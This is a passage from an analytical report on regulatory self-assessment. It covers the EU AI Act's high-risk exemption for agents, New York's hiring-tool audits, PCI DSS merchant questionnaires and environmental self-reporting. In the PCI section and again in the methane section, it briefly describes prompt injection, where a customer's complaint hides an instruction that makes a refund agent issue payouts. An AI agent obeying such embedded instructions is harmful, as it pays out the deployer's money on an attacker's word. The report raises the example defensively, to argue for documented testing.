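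| Improving the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
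| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions an official will need | Recommending a decision in a particular case |

If a system meets one of the conditions, the provider doesn't have to show separately that it is safe. The draft guidelines accept that some risk may remain, but they compensate by interpreting the conditions narrowly and excluding any system that materially influences the outcome of a decision.

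A system that profiles people can't use the exemption, even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling here means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. An agent that files applications by vacancy and flags missing forms could be exempt. If it also ranks applicants by how well they are likely to do the job, it is profiling them and is high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, a tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions could meet the third condition, but it loses the exemption if it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

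A provider also can't exempt a system just by requiring a person to approve the agent's output, although the European Commission accepts human involvement as evidence that a task is narrow or preparatory. The EU classification therefore depends less than ARC's on whether employees read what they approve.

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, and must give the document to a national authority on request (Article 6(4)). According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the document has to explain why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which exemption condition applies and why, and why the system doesn't profile anyone. The provider must also register itself and the system in an EU database (Article 49(2)). These duties make it harder for a provider to avoid finding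 out whether its system is high-risk, because claiming the exemption without a written assessment breaks the law.

Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, must evaluate an exempted system if it has sufficient reason to think the system is high-risk. If it finds that the system is high-risk, the provider must bring it into compliance by a deadline. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline, or if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

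Under Article 80, a provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time pays no fine. This is fair to careful companies, but it also helps a provider with a plausible excuse. If the authority can't prove intent, the provider only has to start complying, and it keeps what it saved in the meantime. The written assessment may be the authority's best evidence of intent, since a provider that described a ranking tool as a filing tool will have to explain why.

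The Act caps fines for breaching a provider's duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the cap is whichever is lower, and the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, extends this to slightly larger firms called small mid-caps. A small provider with a turnover of €20 million risks a fine of at most €600,000. If it sees a 5% chance that an authority will catch it and prove intent, then under the deterrence condition from the previous section, even the maximum fine deters it only if misclassifying the system saves less than about €32,000. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the cap is €60 million, and at the same 5% chance the fine deters only if the saving is below about €3.2 million.

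### Agents made of several parts

A vendor might try to qualify for the exemption by splitting the work among several components. One could extract each applicant's work history, another could count the years of experience, and a third could sort the applications by that number. Each component looks procedural, but together they determine whose application the manager reads first.

The European Commission would classify the three components as a single system, because their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The draft guidelines explicitly apply this approach to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A component can keep its exemption only if it is separable and its output doesn't materially influence how anyone examines an individual case.

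Whoever classifies an agent therefore has to know its whole configuration. If the wholesaler connects a vendor's document sorter to its own ranking script, the vendor's assessment may be correct for the sorter but wrong for the combination.

General-purpose agents raise a different problem because the same product can draft emails or screen job applicants. Their classification depends on their "intended purpose", which the Act determines from the provider's own instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The European Commission doesn't consider it enough for a provider to prohibit all high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote those uses. If the provider's materials present the product as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes them, particularly where they are feasible and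 foreseeable. The law firm Paul, Weiss advises providers of language-model interfaces and agentic platforms to make their documentation, marketing and contracts consistent on this point.

This test is useful because outsiders can apply it without access to the system. A vendor selling a recruitment agent has a commercial reason to advertise that the agent finds the best candidates. If the vendor tells the regulator that the agent only files documents, anyone who compares the two statements can see the conflict. The test is much weaker for an agent that a company builds for itself, since there may be no sales material to compare. A careful vendor can also keep its materials consistent while its customers use the product however they like.

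Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but it released only a draft, on 19 May. Its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still calls them a draft and gives 23 July as the end of the consultation. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But a provider that departs from the guidelines will need a good explanation, because Article 80 directs authorities to use them when re-examining a classification.

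### When a deployer has to classify the system

ARC's questionnaire is for the deployer, but the EU makes the provider responsible for classification. If the wholesaler buys a recruitment agent and uses it as sold, the vendor decides whether the agent is exempt. If the wholesaler develops its own agent and puts it into service under its own name, the wholesaler is the provider, even if nobody else uses the agent.

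Under Article 25, a deployer also becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these matters most for agents. A deployer can turn a general office assistant into a recruitment tool, without writing any code, by giving it a folder of applications and telling it to rank them. The employee who types the instruction may not know that the company has now taken on a provider's duties.

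Article 25 also seems to leave a gap. A deployer that changes a system's purpose becomes a provider only if the change makes the system high-risk. If the wholesaler tells its office assistant to sort applications and considers this a narrow procedural task, it can conclude that the system isn't high-risk and that it hasn't become a provider. The duties to document and register an exemption apply only to providers, so on a literal reading the wholesaler could exempt itself without leaving a record. An authority might answer that the wholesaler had developed a new system and was a provider anyway. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle the point.

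A deployer that becomes a provider may struggle to assess the system because it didn't build it. The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to help by supplying technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. It therefore has a good reason to include such a statement even where the statement wouldn't determine the system's risk class. The deployer would then have to meet a provider's obligations without the original provider's help.

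### Arguments over the register

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that providers should no longer have to register systems they had exempted. Paul, Weiss report that the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected. In Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, Parliament and the Council kept the registration duty but reduced what providers must submit.

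The amended Annex VIII still requires the provider's contact details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the condition the provider relies on. It no longer requires a summary of the provider's reasons or a list of the countries where the system is available.

The case against registration is that it adds paperwork for systems that pose no significant risk, if providers have classified them correctly. Providers must keep a written assessment anyway, which authorities can request. A database full of harmless filing tools might also be of little use to an authority with few inspectors.

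In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council accept that the duty should be cheaper but call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". They have the better argument, because the right to request an assessment is of little use to an authority that doesn't know the assessment exists. A register gives authorities a list of systems they could inspect, and under Article 80 they take it into account when deciding what to check. A rival or a job applicant can also compare the entry for a supposedly preparatory tool with the vendor's advertising.

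Removing the summary of reasons probably saves providers little work, since they still have to write those reasons down for their own files. Outsiders lose more, because they can now see that a provider considers its recruitment tool "preparatory" but not why.

The public sees even less of systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, because their entries go into a restricted part of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. Article 49(4) doesn't require these entries to state which condition the provider relies on for its exemption, so even an authority with access may have to request the assessment to find out.

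The register also misses some of the companies that most need checking. A provider has to document and register an exemption only if it accepts that its system has a use listed in Annex III. A vendor that calls its product "document software" and denies that it is for recruitment doesn't have to do either. A competitor that admits the recruitment use and claims an exemption appears on the register, so an authority that inspected only registered systems would check the more candid company and miss the other. Article 80's procedure likewise covers only systems that providers have exempted under Article 6(3), so authorities would have to use other powers to pursue the first vendor.

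The amendment also moved the start of the Annex III duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It didn't postpone Articles 49 and 80, but both depend on a classification under Article 6, so they can have little effect on exemptions before then. Systems already in use by 2 December 2027 generally come under the high-risk rules only once their design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. Companies that update their agents in small steps will have to judge for themselves when those steps add up to a significant change.

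Which authority checks an agent will often depend on who built its language model. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* generally puts the AI Office, part of the Commission, in charge when the same company develops both the model and the system. The AI Office can enter business premises, order a company to provide access to its system, and charge companies that have broken the rules for the cost of enforcement. A national authority would normally check an agent that the wholesaler built on another company's model. National authorities will therefore probably be responsible for most agents that companies assemble for their own use.

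### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. These duties apply only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

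If the wholesaler hired in New York and weighted its agent's score at 30% and an interview at 40%, the law wouldn't cover the agent. Outsiders can't see those weights, and the wholesaler may never have written them down. Under the EU's draft guidelines, though, a tool that ranks applicants remains high-risk no matter how much weight the interview carries.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents the law required, much as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

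These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. If the law covered all 391, fewer than 5% published the required audit, but if it covered only the 18 that published one, every covered employer met that requirement. An employer with no notice on its website may not use a hiring tool, may give the tool's output too little weight for the law to apply, or may be breaking the law. The website looks the same in all three cases, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Even a covered employer may lawfully have no notice on its website, because it can notify candidates by post or email instead.

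This is why unraveling doesn't work here. It depends on everyone having something to report, but many New York employers have nothing. A job applicant who assumed the worst about every silent employer would often be wrong, so an employer with a bad audit can conceal it by staying silent.

The audits report impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by the rate for the group selected most often. US employment discrimination cases often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the published audits reported ratios above it. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain this, since an employer with a poor result can decide that the law doesn't apply and publish nothing. Alternatively, the tools may simply have performed well. The published audits alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

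A regulator can demand records that a job seeker can't see, but New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection made little progress in enforcing Local Law 144. It relied largely on complaints, and *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, reported that the department had received only two. When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline to test the complaints process, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Complaints were unlikely to expose many violations anyway, because applicants who receive no notice usually don't know that software scored them.

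The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. If all 17 were real, the department had caught about one in seventeen of the violations at those companies. The true rate may be higher, since some of the companies may have had a lawful reason not to publish. But the gap suggests that detection can be very unlikely even when an authority examines a company. Local Law 144 treats each day of unlawful use as a separate violation, with penalties of up to $1,500, so an employer could owe a large total, but only if it is caught.

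The city could require every employer that uses a scoring tool to file a short statement, even if the employer considers itself exempt. An employer that filed nothing would then either have no such tool or be breaking the rule. Employers could still hide their tools, but an inspector who found an undeclared one could prove a violation without first arguing about how much weight the employer gave its scores. The EU's register similarly covers providers that claim an exemption, but not those that deny having a listed use.

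The Federal Reserve's April 2026 model-risk guidance, SR 26-2, does not cover agentic AI. A US bank that wants to deploy an agent therefore can't use it to decide which checks the agent needs.

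## Payment card security: merchants that assess themselves

Merchants that accept payment cards have reported on their own security to their banks for about twenty years. Of the existing self-assessment schemes, theirs is the closest to a declaration that determines an AI agent's controls, because a merchant's description of its systems determines which controls it has to confirm.

A card payment involves four kinds of company. The merchant is the shop. A card brand, such as Visa or Mastercard, runs the payment network. One bank issues the customer's card, and another, called the acquiring bank or acquirer, holds the merchant's account and receives the payments. All four have to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which Visa first released in December 2004. The PCI Security Standards Council, formed in 2006, now maintains the standard, according to Verizon's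 *2024 Payment Security Report*. The standard's twelve main requirements include protecting stored card data, limiting who can reach it and testing systems regularly.

The Council also writes the questionnaires, but the brands and acquirers decide who has to fill them in, according to Malone (2025) in *Important Updates Announced for Merchants Validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A*. On its *PCI DSS compliance* page, Visa makes each acquirer responsible for its merchants. No US federal law requires compliance, as Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) note in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, although a few states' laws mention the standard. The scheme therefore rests mainly on contracts. A merchant needs an acquirer to take cards, and the acquirer asks for the completed paperwork.

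### Who needs an outside assessor

The number of transactions a merchant handles each year largely decides how it has to prove compliance. These are Visa's levels:

| Level | Visa transactions a year | Annual proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | Full report by a qualified assessor, or by the merchant's own staff if a company officer signs it |
| 2 | 1 million to 6 million | Self-assessment questionnaire |
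| 3 | 20,000 to 1 million online | Self-assessment questionnaire |
| 4 | Fewer than 20,000 online, or up to 1 million in all | Self-assessment questionnaire, or an alternative the acquirer chooses |

Many merchants must also have an approved company scan their systems over the internet every quarter. SecurityMetrics, which sells assessments, says in its *Guide to PCI Compliance Merchant Levels* that a Level 2 merchant may need a certified assessor on staff before it can use the questionnaire.

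Sorting merchants by volume makes good use of assessors' time. An old American Banker article, *Visa Updates PCI Compliance Data*, put the number of US merchants with more than a million Visa transactions at about 1,252. Those with more than six million handled about half of all Visa transactions, so assessors could cover that half by visiting a small number of companies. Assessors don't visit small merchants, which make up most of the total.

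A merchant would also struggle to understate its volume, because the acquirer processes the payments and can count them. This is the most important difference from AI agents. The wholesaler's bank can see refunds leaving the account but can't tell which ones an agent approved. An agent scheme that copied the card industry would need a measure of risk that someone other than the deployer already records.

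A merchant's requirements depend on more than its transaction volume. An acquirer can impose the Level 1 requirements on a small merchant that it considers high-risk or that has suffered a breach, according to the University of British Columbia's (UBC) guidance for merchants. Mastercard can move any merchant to Level 1 at its discretion, according to VikingCloud (2021), a security vendor. Visa excuses some US merchants from proving compliance if at least 75% of their transactions go through chip terminals or similarly secure technology.

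### How a merchant's set-up selects its questionnaire

Suppose the wholesaler opens an online shop that takes cards. The questionnaire it must complete depends on how the shop collects card numbers. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire Instructions and Guidelines* (2025) gives the number of requirements for each collection method.

| How the shop takes payment | Questionnaire | Requirements |
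|---|---|---|
| A payment company runs the whole site and the merchant has no access to it | SAQ A | 14 |
| The shop redirects customers to a payment company | SAQ A | 27 |
| The shop's page embeds a payment company's form | SAQ A | 27 |
| The shop's page creates the form, or loads scripts that help to create it, but the card number goes straight to the payment company | SAQ A-EP | 139 |
| Any other arrangement, such as receiving card numbers on the shop's own site | SAQ D | All |

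SAQ D covers the whole standard. Rahaman and colleagues counted 340 questions in the 2018 version, although a question on that form doesn't correspond exactly to a requirement on the current forms.

Much of the difference in length reflects a difference in risk, since thieves can't steal card numbers that a merchant doesn't store. If the wholesaler stops storing card numbers and hands its payment page to a specialist, it reduces both its risk and its paperwork.

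The wholesaler could also get the shorter form by describing its shop wrongly. A merchant can use SAQ A only if every part of its payment page comes directly from the payment company. If an employee overlooks one script on the wholesaler's own site that helps to build the page, the wholesaler will assess itself against 27 requirements instead of 139. The Council encourages merchants to check their choice of form with the acquirer, but merchants have to confirm their own eligibility.

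The merchant then does its own testing. In the PCI Security Standards Council's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire D for Merchants and Attestation of Compliance* (2024), "In Place" means that the merchant has performed the expected tests, which may involve examining settings, watching a procedure or interviewing staff. A company officer signs a statement that the form "fairly represents the results of the merchant's assessment in all material respects". An officer could honestly sign this after a poor assessment, but not if nobody had run the tests. ARC's questionnaire would be better if each score came with a similar statement of what the deployer did to arrive at it.

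A merchant can also answer "Not in Place", declare itself non-compliant and give a date by which it expects to comply. The acquirer may ask for an action plan. This gives an honest merchant an alternative to lying or refusing cards, provided the acquirer accepts such answers.

The comparison with agent declarations is weaker in other ways. PCI DSS protects one kind of asset, card data, with a long list of agreed controls, whereas an agent might send money, delete files or insult a customer. Anyone who loads a checkout page can also see part of the merchant's set-up, including where the payment form comes from, but an outsider can't see whether the refund agent has permission to post to the ledger.

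Formally, ARC's tier determines which controls a deployer needs, while a short PCI questionnaire reduces only what the merchant has to prove. According to Malone, requirements that the Council removes from a questionnaire remain in the standard. In practice, a small shop probably does only what is on its form.

### The script requirements that left SAQ A

Online shops load scripts from other companies for analytics, advertising and chat. These scripts run in the customer's browser, so an attacker who tampers with one may be able to copy card numbers as customers type them. A shop that embeds a payment company's form is also exposed, because a malicious script on the surrounding page can replace the real form with a fake.

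Verizon's report describes two breaches in 2018, one at an airline that affected 380,000 transactions and one at a ticket seller, where attackers used a chatbot script. It also reports that Source Defense, which sells protection against such attacks, counted 51,968 scripts on the payment pages of 7,075 websites, or about seven per site.

Version 4.0 of the standard, released in 2022, added two requirements on these scripts. Under 6.4.3, merchants have to list the scripts on their payment pages, authorise each one and check that nobody has altered it. Under 11.6.1, they need a way to detect unauthorised changes to the page. The Council included both in SAQ A, along with 12.3.1, which requires a risk analysis to support 11.6.1. All three were due to take effect on 31 March 2025.

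*The Verizon 2024 Payment Security Report*, a September 2024 presentation on the Council's website (van Oosten and Ward, 2024), described the scripts on shopping sites as "Unmonitored, Unmanaged, Unprotected". Ward worked for Source Defense, so he had a product to sell. On 30 January 2025, the Council announced that it was removing all three requirements from SAQ A. Instead, merchants would have to confirm that their site is "not susceptible to attacks from scripts" that could affect their e-commerce systems.

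Malone says the reason was industry feedback about how complex the script requirements were to implement. She describes SAQ A as a balance between security needs and reasonable requirements, and points out that brands and acquirers can still ask for more.

Merchants then wanted to know how to confirm this. The PCI Security Standards Council published *How does an e-commerce merchant meet the SAQ A eligibility criteria*, which it said was a response to requests for greater clarity. The document gives merchants two options. A merchant can protect its page with techniques such as those in requirements 6.4.3 and 11.6.1, or it can get confirmation from its payment company that the embedded form, installed as instructed, includes protection against script attacks. The condition applies only to merchants that embed a payment form, not to those that redirect customers or outsource the whole process.

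There is a reasonable case for the change. A shop with three employees can't do much to analyse scripts, and if the questionnaire had required it to, the owner might well have ticked the box without doing the analysis. The payment company understands its own payment form far better and can do the work once for the many merchants it serves.

But the new wording is a worse question. An inspector can check whether a merchant has a list of authorised scripts. "Not susceptible" is a conclusion about every attack that someone might try, and few security engineers would sign it without qualification. The Council's later answer helps by naming two things a merchant can do. But the payment company's assurance holds only if the merchant followed the instructions, and the merchant's word may be the only evidence that it did.

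The condition also penalises merchants for admitting doubt. A merchant that embeds a payment form and can't confirm that its site is safe no longer qualifies for SAQ A and would have to use a longer questionnaire, with at least 139 requirements instead of 27. A merchant that ticks the box without checking can still use the short one. If the payment company won't vouch for its form, a careful merchant still has to do much the same work as before the change, so in that situation the change mostly reduces work for merchants that don't check.

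The Council hadn't concluded that the attacks had stopped. Its April 2025 guidelines still explain that SAQ A contains extra controls because of common breaches of SAQ A merchants. The Council deleted the two script requirements from the list of those controls and left the ones on external scans.

A scheme for AI agents could easily make the same mistake. The refund agent reads customers' messages, and a customer might hide an instruction in a complaint to make the agent pay out, an attack known as prompt injection. A hurried employee would tick a box saying the agent is "not susceptible to prompt injection". It would be better to have the wholesaler list which tests it ran, when it ran them and how many attacks succeeded.

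### A test shop with 35 flaws

The most detailed experiment on PCI certification dates from 2019, when an earlier version of the standard applied. Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop with 35 security flaws and hired six scanning services to examine it, four of them on the Council's approved list. An outsider could in principle detect 29 of the flaws, and a scanner should have withheld certification until 26 of those were fixed.

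Each service first scanned the shop with every flaw in place. The researchers then fixed only what that service told them to fix and ordered another scan, repeating this until the shop passed. The best service found 21 of the 29 detectable flaws and the worst found 7. All six certified the shop. With the approved services, between 7 and 18 of the detectable flaws remained when it passed.

None of the services detected that the shop sent login details over an unencrypted connection. All six detected that its database was open to the internet, but only two required a repair, although the Council's guidelines treat this flaw as an automatic failure. Better detection wouldn't have made the other four require one. The merchant chooses and pays its scanning company, a conflict of interest that also affects other kinds of auditor.

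When Rahaman and colleagues sent the Council their results, it replied that it routinely warns or removes scanning companies based on customers' feedback. Customers probably report slow or rude service, but a merchant that has passed an easy scan has little reason to complain that it was too easy.

The researchers also checked 1,203 real shopping sites for 17 flaws that they could look for without disrupting anything. They found at least one violation on 1,135 sites (94%), and on 1,031 (86%) they found one that should have disqualified the merchant.

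The second figure depends heavily on one flaw. On 760 sites, the page loaded scripts from elsewhere without checking whether anyone had tampered with them, which the researchers counted as disqualifying. If that criterion is dropped as too strict, between 43% and 66% of the sites would still fail, since 520 sites had two or more disqualifying flaws. Even the lower end of that range is bad. The most common disqualifying flaw in 2019 was also closely related to the attacks that the Council later tried to address with requirements it then dropped from SAQ A.

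The scan can't show how many merchants gave false answers, because the researchers didn't have the sites' questionnaires. They assumed most sites had passed an external scan, since acquirers ask for one. Some may not have needed one, because the Council added external scans to SAQ A only in version 4 of the standard. A vulnerable site might belong to a merchant that lied, one that never checked, one whose scanner missed the flaw, or one that admitted the problem to an acquirer that did nothing.

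Rahaman and colleagues' analysis of the questionnaire itself is less dated. Of the 340 questions in SAQ D, an outside scanner could check only 31 automatically. Of the 309 it could not check (91%), 271 concerned company policies or the capabilities of the merchant's software. For all 309, the acquirer had to trust the merchant or send someone to inspect, and most merchants were not inspected.

They also found no direct legal penalty for a false answer. Such an answer might still violate the merchant's contract with its acquirer, or even amount to fraud, but they say the likely consequence is a fine from a card brand after a data breach.

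### Compliance between assessments

Verizon assesses companies against the standard and publishes the share that are fully compliant at an interim assessment, some months before the annual one. Nearly all of these companies had passed an earlier assessment, so the figures show how well companies stay compliant. The control gap is the average share of required controls that assessors found missing.

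| Year | Fully compliant | Control gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

In 2023 only about one company in seven had every control in place, but the average company was missing fewer than one control in twenty. The two columns differ so much because a company with hundreds of controls falls short of full compliance if a single one lapses. How much a lapse matters depends on the control. Companies did worst at regularly testing their systems and networks, a requirement that only 47.6% fully met. Without those tests, they would be slower to notice when other controls failed.

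Full compliance fell from 32.4% to 14.3%, but the samples seem to have been small. Verizon's published percentages would fit about 34 companies in 2022, 11 of them fully compliant, and about 63 in 2023, nine of them fully compliant. In 2018, by contrast, Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years* reported that Verizon was adding about 400 assessments a year to its data. Verizon considers the 2021 results unreliable and suggests that the move to version 4.0 distracted companies in 2023.

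Verizon also has a commercial interest in finding that compliance decays between assessments, because it has sold PCI assessments since 2002 and employs more than 100 assessors (Verizon, 2024). That doesn't make the finding wrong, and high failure rates aren't new. Digital Transactions reported that 92.5% of companies failed their interim assessment in Verizon's 2013 report, 88.9% in the 2014 report and 80% in a later one, compared with 85.7% in 2023.

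Assessors checked these companies, but most merchants only fill in a questionnaire. Self-assessing merchants may do worse because nobody visits, or better because a small shop with an embedded payment form has much less to maintain. Either way, the series gives a reason not to rely on old declarations. If companies let their controls lapse even when they expect an assessor within months, a form that the wholesaler signed in January is weak evidence about its agent in October.

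### Who pays after a breach

If a merchant doesn't comply, Visa can charge its acquirer a "non-compliance assessment", which is in effect a fine. The acquirer must pay it and must not tell the merchant that Visa imposed the charge on the merchant. The acquirer can recover the money from the merchant if their contract allows it, as such contracts usually do.

This arrangement gives the acquirer a reason to care whether its merchants tell the truth, and the acquirer can stop serving those it doesn't trust. But Rahaman and colleagues point out that banks and brands receive millions of scan reports and questionnaires, and suspect that the recipients don't examine them well. An acquirer also loses income when it drops a merchant. Most deployers of AI agents have no counterpart to the acquirer, although an insurer that asks about security before selling a policy is fairly similar.

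A merchant usually faces a penalty only after a breach, and a breach is unlikely in any given year. Suppose proper script controls would cost a shop $20,000 a year, and the yearly chance that thieves strike and investigators trace the theft to the shop is 1%. Under the deterrence condition given earlier, the penalty would have to be about $2 million to make skipping the controls unprofitable. Many small shops couldn't pay that and would close instead.

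Visa may waive the charge if a forensic investigation finds no evidence that the merchant was non-compliant before or during the breach. This should reward merchants that complied, but only if investigators sometimes reach that conclusion. Verizon and others in the payments industry have often claimed that no breached company has been found fully compliant at the time of its breach.

If the claim is accurate, luck is a poor explanation for a long run of breached companies found non-compliant. If compliance made no difference to the risk of a breach, and only 14.3% of companies were fully compliant, the lowest figure in Verizon's table, the chance of finding no compliant company among 20 breached ones would be about 5%. A higher compliance rate would make that chance even lower. Either compliance protects merchants, or investigators judge breached companies more harshly than assessors judge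 others.

There are good reasons to suspect the second. An annual assessor samples sites and devices on a particular day, whereas an investigator knows that someone broke in, follows the thief's route and needs to find only one lapse among hundreds of controls. Given Verizon's own figures, the same effort would probably turn up a lapse at most companies that nobody had attacked. Thieves stole details of 40 million cards from the retailer Target in 2013, when it was officially compliant. If an investigator later finds a missing control at such a company, people can say that the standard didn't fail, so no breach could ever count against it.

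Judging merchants harshly after a breach also weakens their incentive to comply. If investigators find fault with almost every breached merchant, one that spent $20,000 on controls pays the same penalty after a breach as one that spent nothing. The spending benefits the merchant only if the controls prevent the breach. Kaplow and Shavell identified the same problem with inspectors who wrongly condemn honest firms.

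### Whether compliance reduces breaches

Some evidence suggests that the controls help. Van Oosten told eWeek that only 8.4% of organisations with a confirmed card breach were meeting the requirement on logging and monitoring at the time. In Verizon's 2023 sample, 60.3% of companies fully met that requirement at their interim assessment. The figures come from different years and different kinds of inspection, but the gap is large. But investigators need logs to reconstruct a theft, so they are especially likely to notice missing ones.

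An early Verizon report, which Security Magazine covered, found that companies struggled most with the requirements to protect stored data, monitor access and test systems, which deal with the areas most vulnerable to breaches. It also found that the standard addresses the most common methods of attack. This makes it plausible that compliance helps prevent breaches, but Verizon didn't compare breach rates at similar companies with and without the controls.

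No independent study seems to have made this comparison. It would require measuring each merchant's security before any breach. Acquirers are in the best position to attempt it, because they hold the questionnaires and often learn which merchants have lost card data. They could send assessors to a random sample of merchants, record how many answers were wrong, and follow the whole sample for several years to see which merchants lost card data. Even a null result would be useful, because acquirers could use it to identify questions they could stop asking.

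## Environmental self-reporting and self-audits

Pollution is easier to study than card security because it leaves physical traces, so researchers can sometimes compare what a company reported with what it emitted. Environmental regulators rely on self-assessment in three main ways: factories report their own emissions, companies audit themselves and disclose violations in exchange for lower fines, and carmakers test their own cars.

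### What factories report and what monitors measure

The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) is the US government's public record of the toxic chemicals that industrial sites release into the air, water and soil. It dates from a 1986 law and publishes data from more than 21,000 sites, according to ProPublica. The sites supply the figures themselves. GAO's *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*, a report by Congress's audit office, said the inventory covered 581 chemicals. A site that uses more than a set amount of any of these chemicals must either file a detailed form or certify on a shorter one that it doesn't have to. The company itself decides whether it qualifies for the shorter form, as with the EU's exemption.

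Often nobody measures the release. A site may instead calculate it by subtracting the quantity of a chemical in its products from the quantity it bought, a method that the National Academies discuss in a chapter on checking such estimates. A small, innocent error in a large quantity can cause a large error in the difference. Suppose a paint factory buys 1,000,000 pounds of solvent and ships 990,000 pounds of it in paint, so that it should report a release of 10,000 pounds. If its purchase records are 1% too low, it will report no release, and if they are 1% too high, it will report twice the true amount.

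De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported to the TRI with concentrations of the same chemicals measured by Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) air monitors. Plants had reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar drops. This is a reason to suspect the reports, but monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from plants too small to report, and weather affects their readings, so concentrations can stay high after an honest plant has cut its emissions.

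Their other test doesn't depend on where the monitors are. In many collections of measurements, about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9, a pattern called Benford's law. If the monitor readings for a chemical follow a pattern of this kind, the plants' reports should too. For lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, the reports did not. People who invent or guess numbers tend to produce the wrong mix of first digits. For example, a manager who doesn't know the amount may well write "500 pounds". The test can find figures that nobody measured, but it can't distinguish deliberate lies from careless guesses.

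Errors can also make a company look worse than it is. ProPublica came across TRI data that suggested flagrant misconduct and staggering effects on health, and found that none of it was true. The data had been on EPA's website, yet it had prompted no public outcry or enforcement. A company is unlikely to lie to make itself look bad, so the false record was probably a mistake. If nobody questioned it, an error that made the company look better would probably have lasted even longer.

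EPA checks TRI reports for mistakes. In January 2017, its *TRI Data Quality* page listed checks for large changes from year to year, for sites that enter identical quantities for more than two years, and for sites that report different figures to different EPA programmes. A computer can easily run these checks on every report, and an agent scheme could copy them. They won't catch a company that reports the same plausible false figures to everyone.

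### When the formula is wrong

A company can follow the reporting rules exactly and still greatly underreport its emissions. Methane from oil and gas production is the best-documented case. *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin et al., 2024) combined 15 aerial surveys of six US regions that produce 52% of the country's onshore oil and 29% of its gas. It estimated that 2.95% of the gas produced in those regions escaped, roughly three times the rate in the government's national inventory. Regional loss rates ranged from 0.75% to 9.63%.

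EPA builds that inventory largely by counting equipment and multiplying by average emission rates, and it draws partly on operators' own reports. The comparison therefore tests the method more than it tests any operator's honesty. The method fails because emissions are concentrated at a few sites. In 11 of the 15 surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites produced at least half of all well-site emissions.

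Suppose 99 sites each leak one kilogram an hour and the hundredth, which has a stuck valve, leaks 201, for a total of 300 kilograms an hour. If every operator uses a formula that assumes one kilogram per site, the reported total is 100, even though they have all filled in the form correctly. Heavier fines for false reports would not correct this undercount. The regulator would have to change the formula or measure the sites.

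The loss estimate for the refund agent could go wrong in much the same way. If the wholesaler bases it on a typical month of small mistakes, it will leave out a Friday evening when customers discover a phrase that makes the agent issue refunds. An assessor who checked only the arithmetic would miss this omission.

### The Audit Policy's terms

Coors's experience with its brewery, described earlier, was one of several cases that led companies to demand protection for violations they had found themselves. Some states made self-audit documents confidential, and some granted immunity. EPA thought this went too far, and in 1995 it offered narrower protection under its Audit Policy, which it revised in 2000.

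EPA divides a fine into two parts. One takes back what the company gained by breaking the rules, and the other, the "gravity" component, punishes it. As Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, explain, the policy cancels the whole punitive part if the company:

- found the violation through a systematic programme of auditing;
- disclosed it voluntarily within 21 days, before the government or a private plaintiff prompted it to;
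- corrected it within 60 days;
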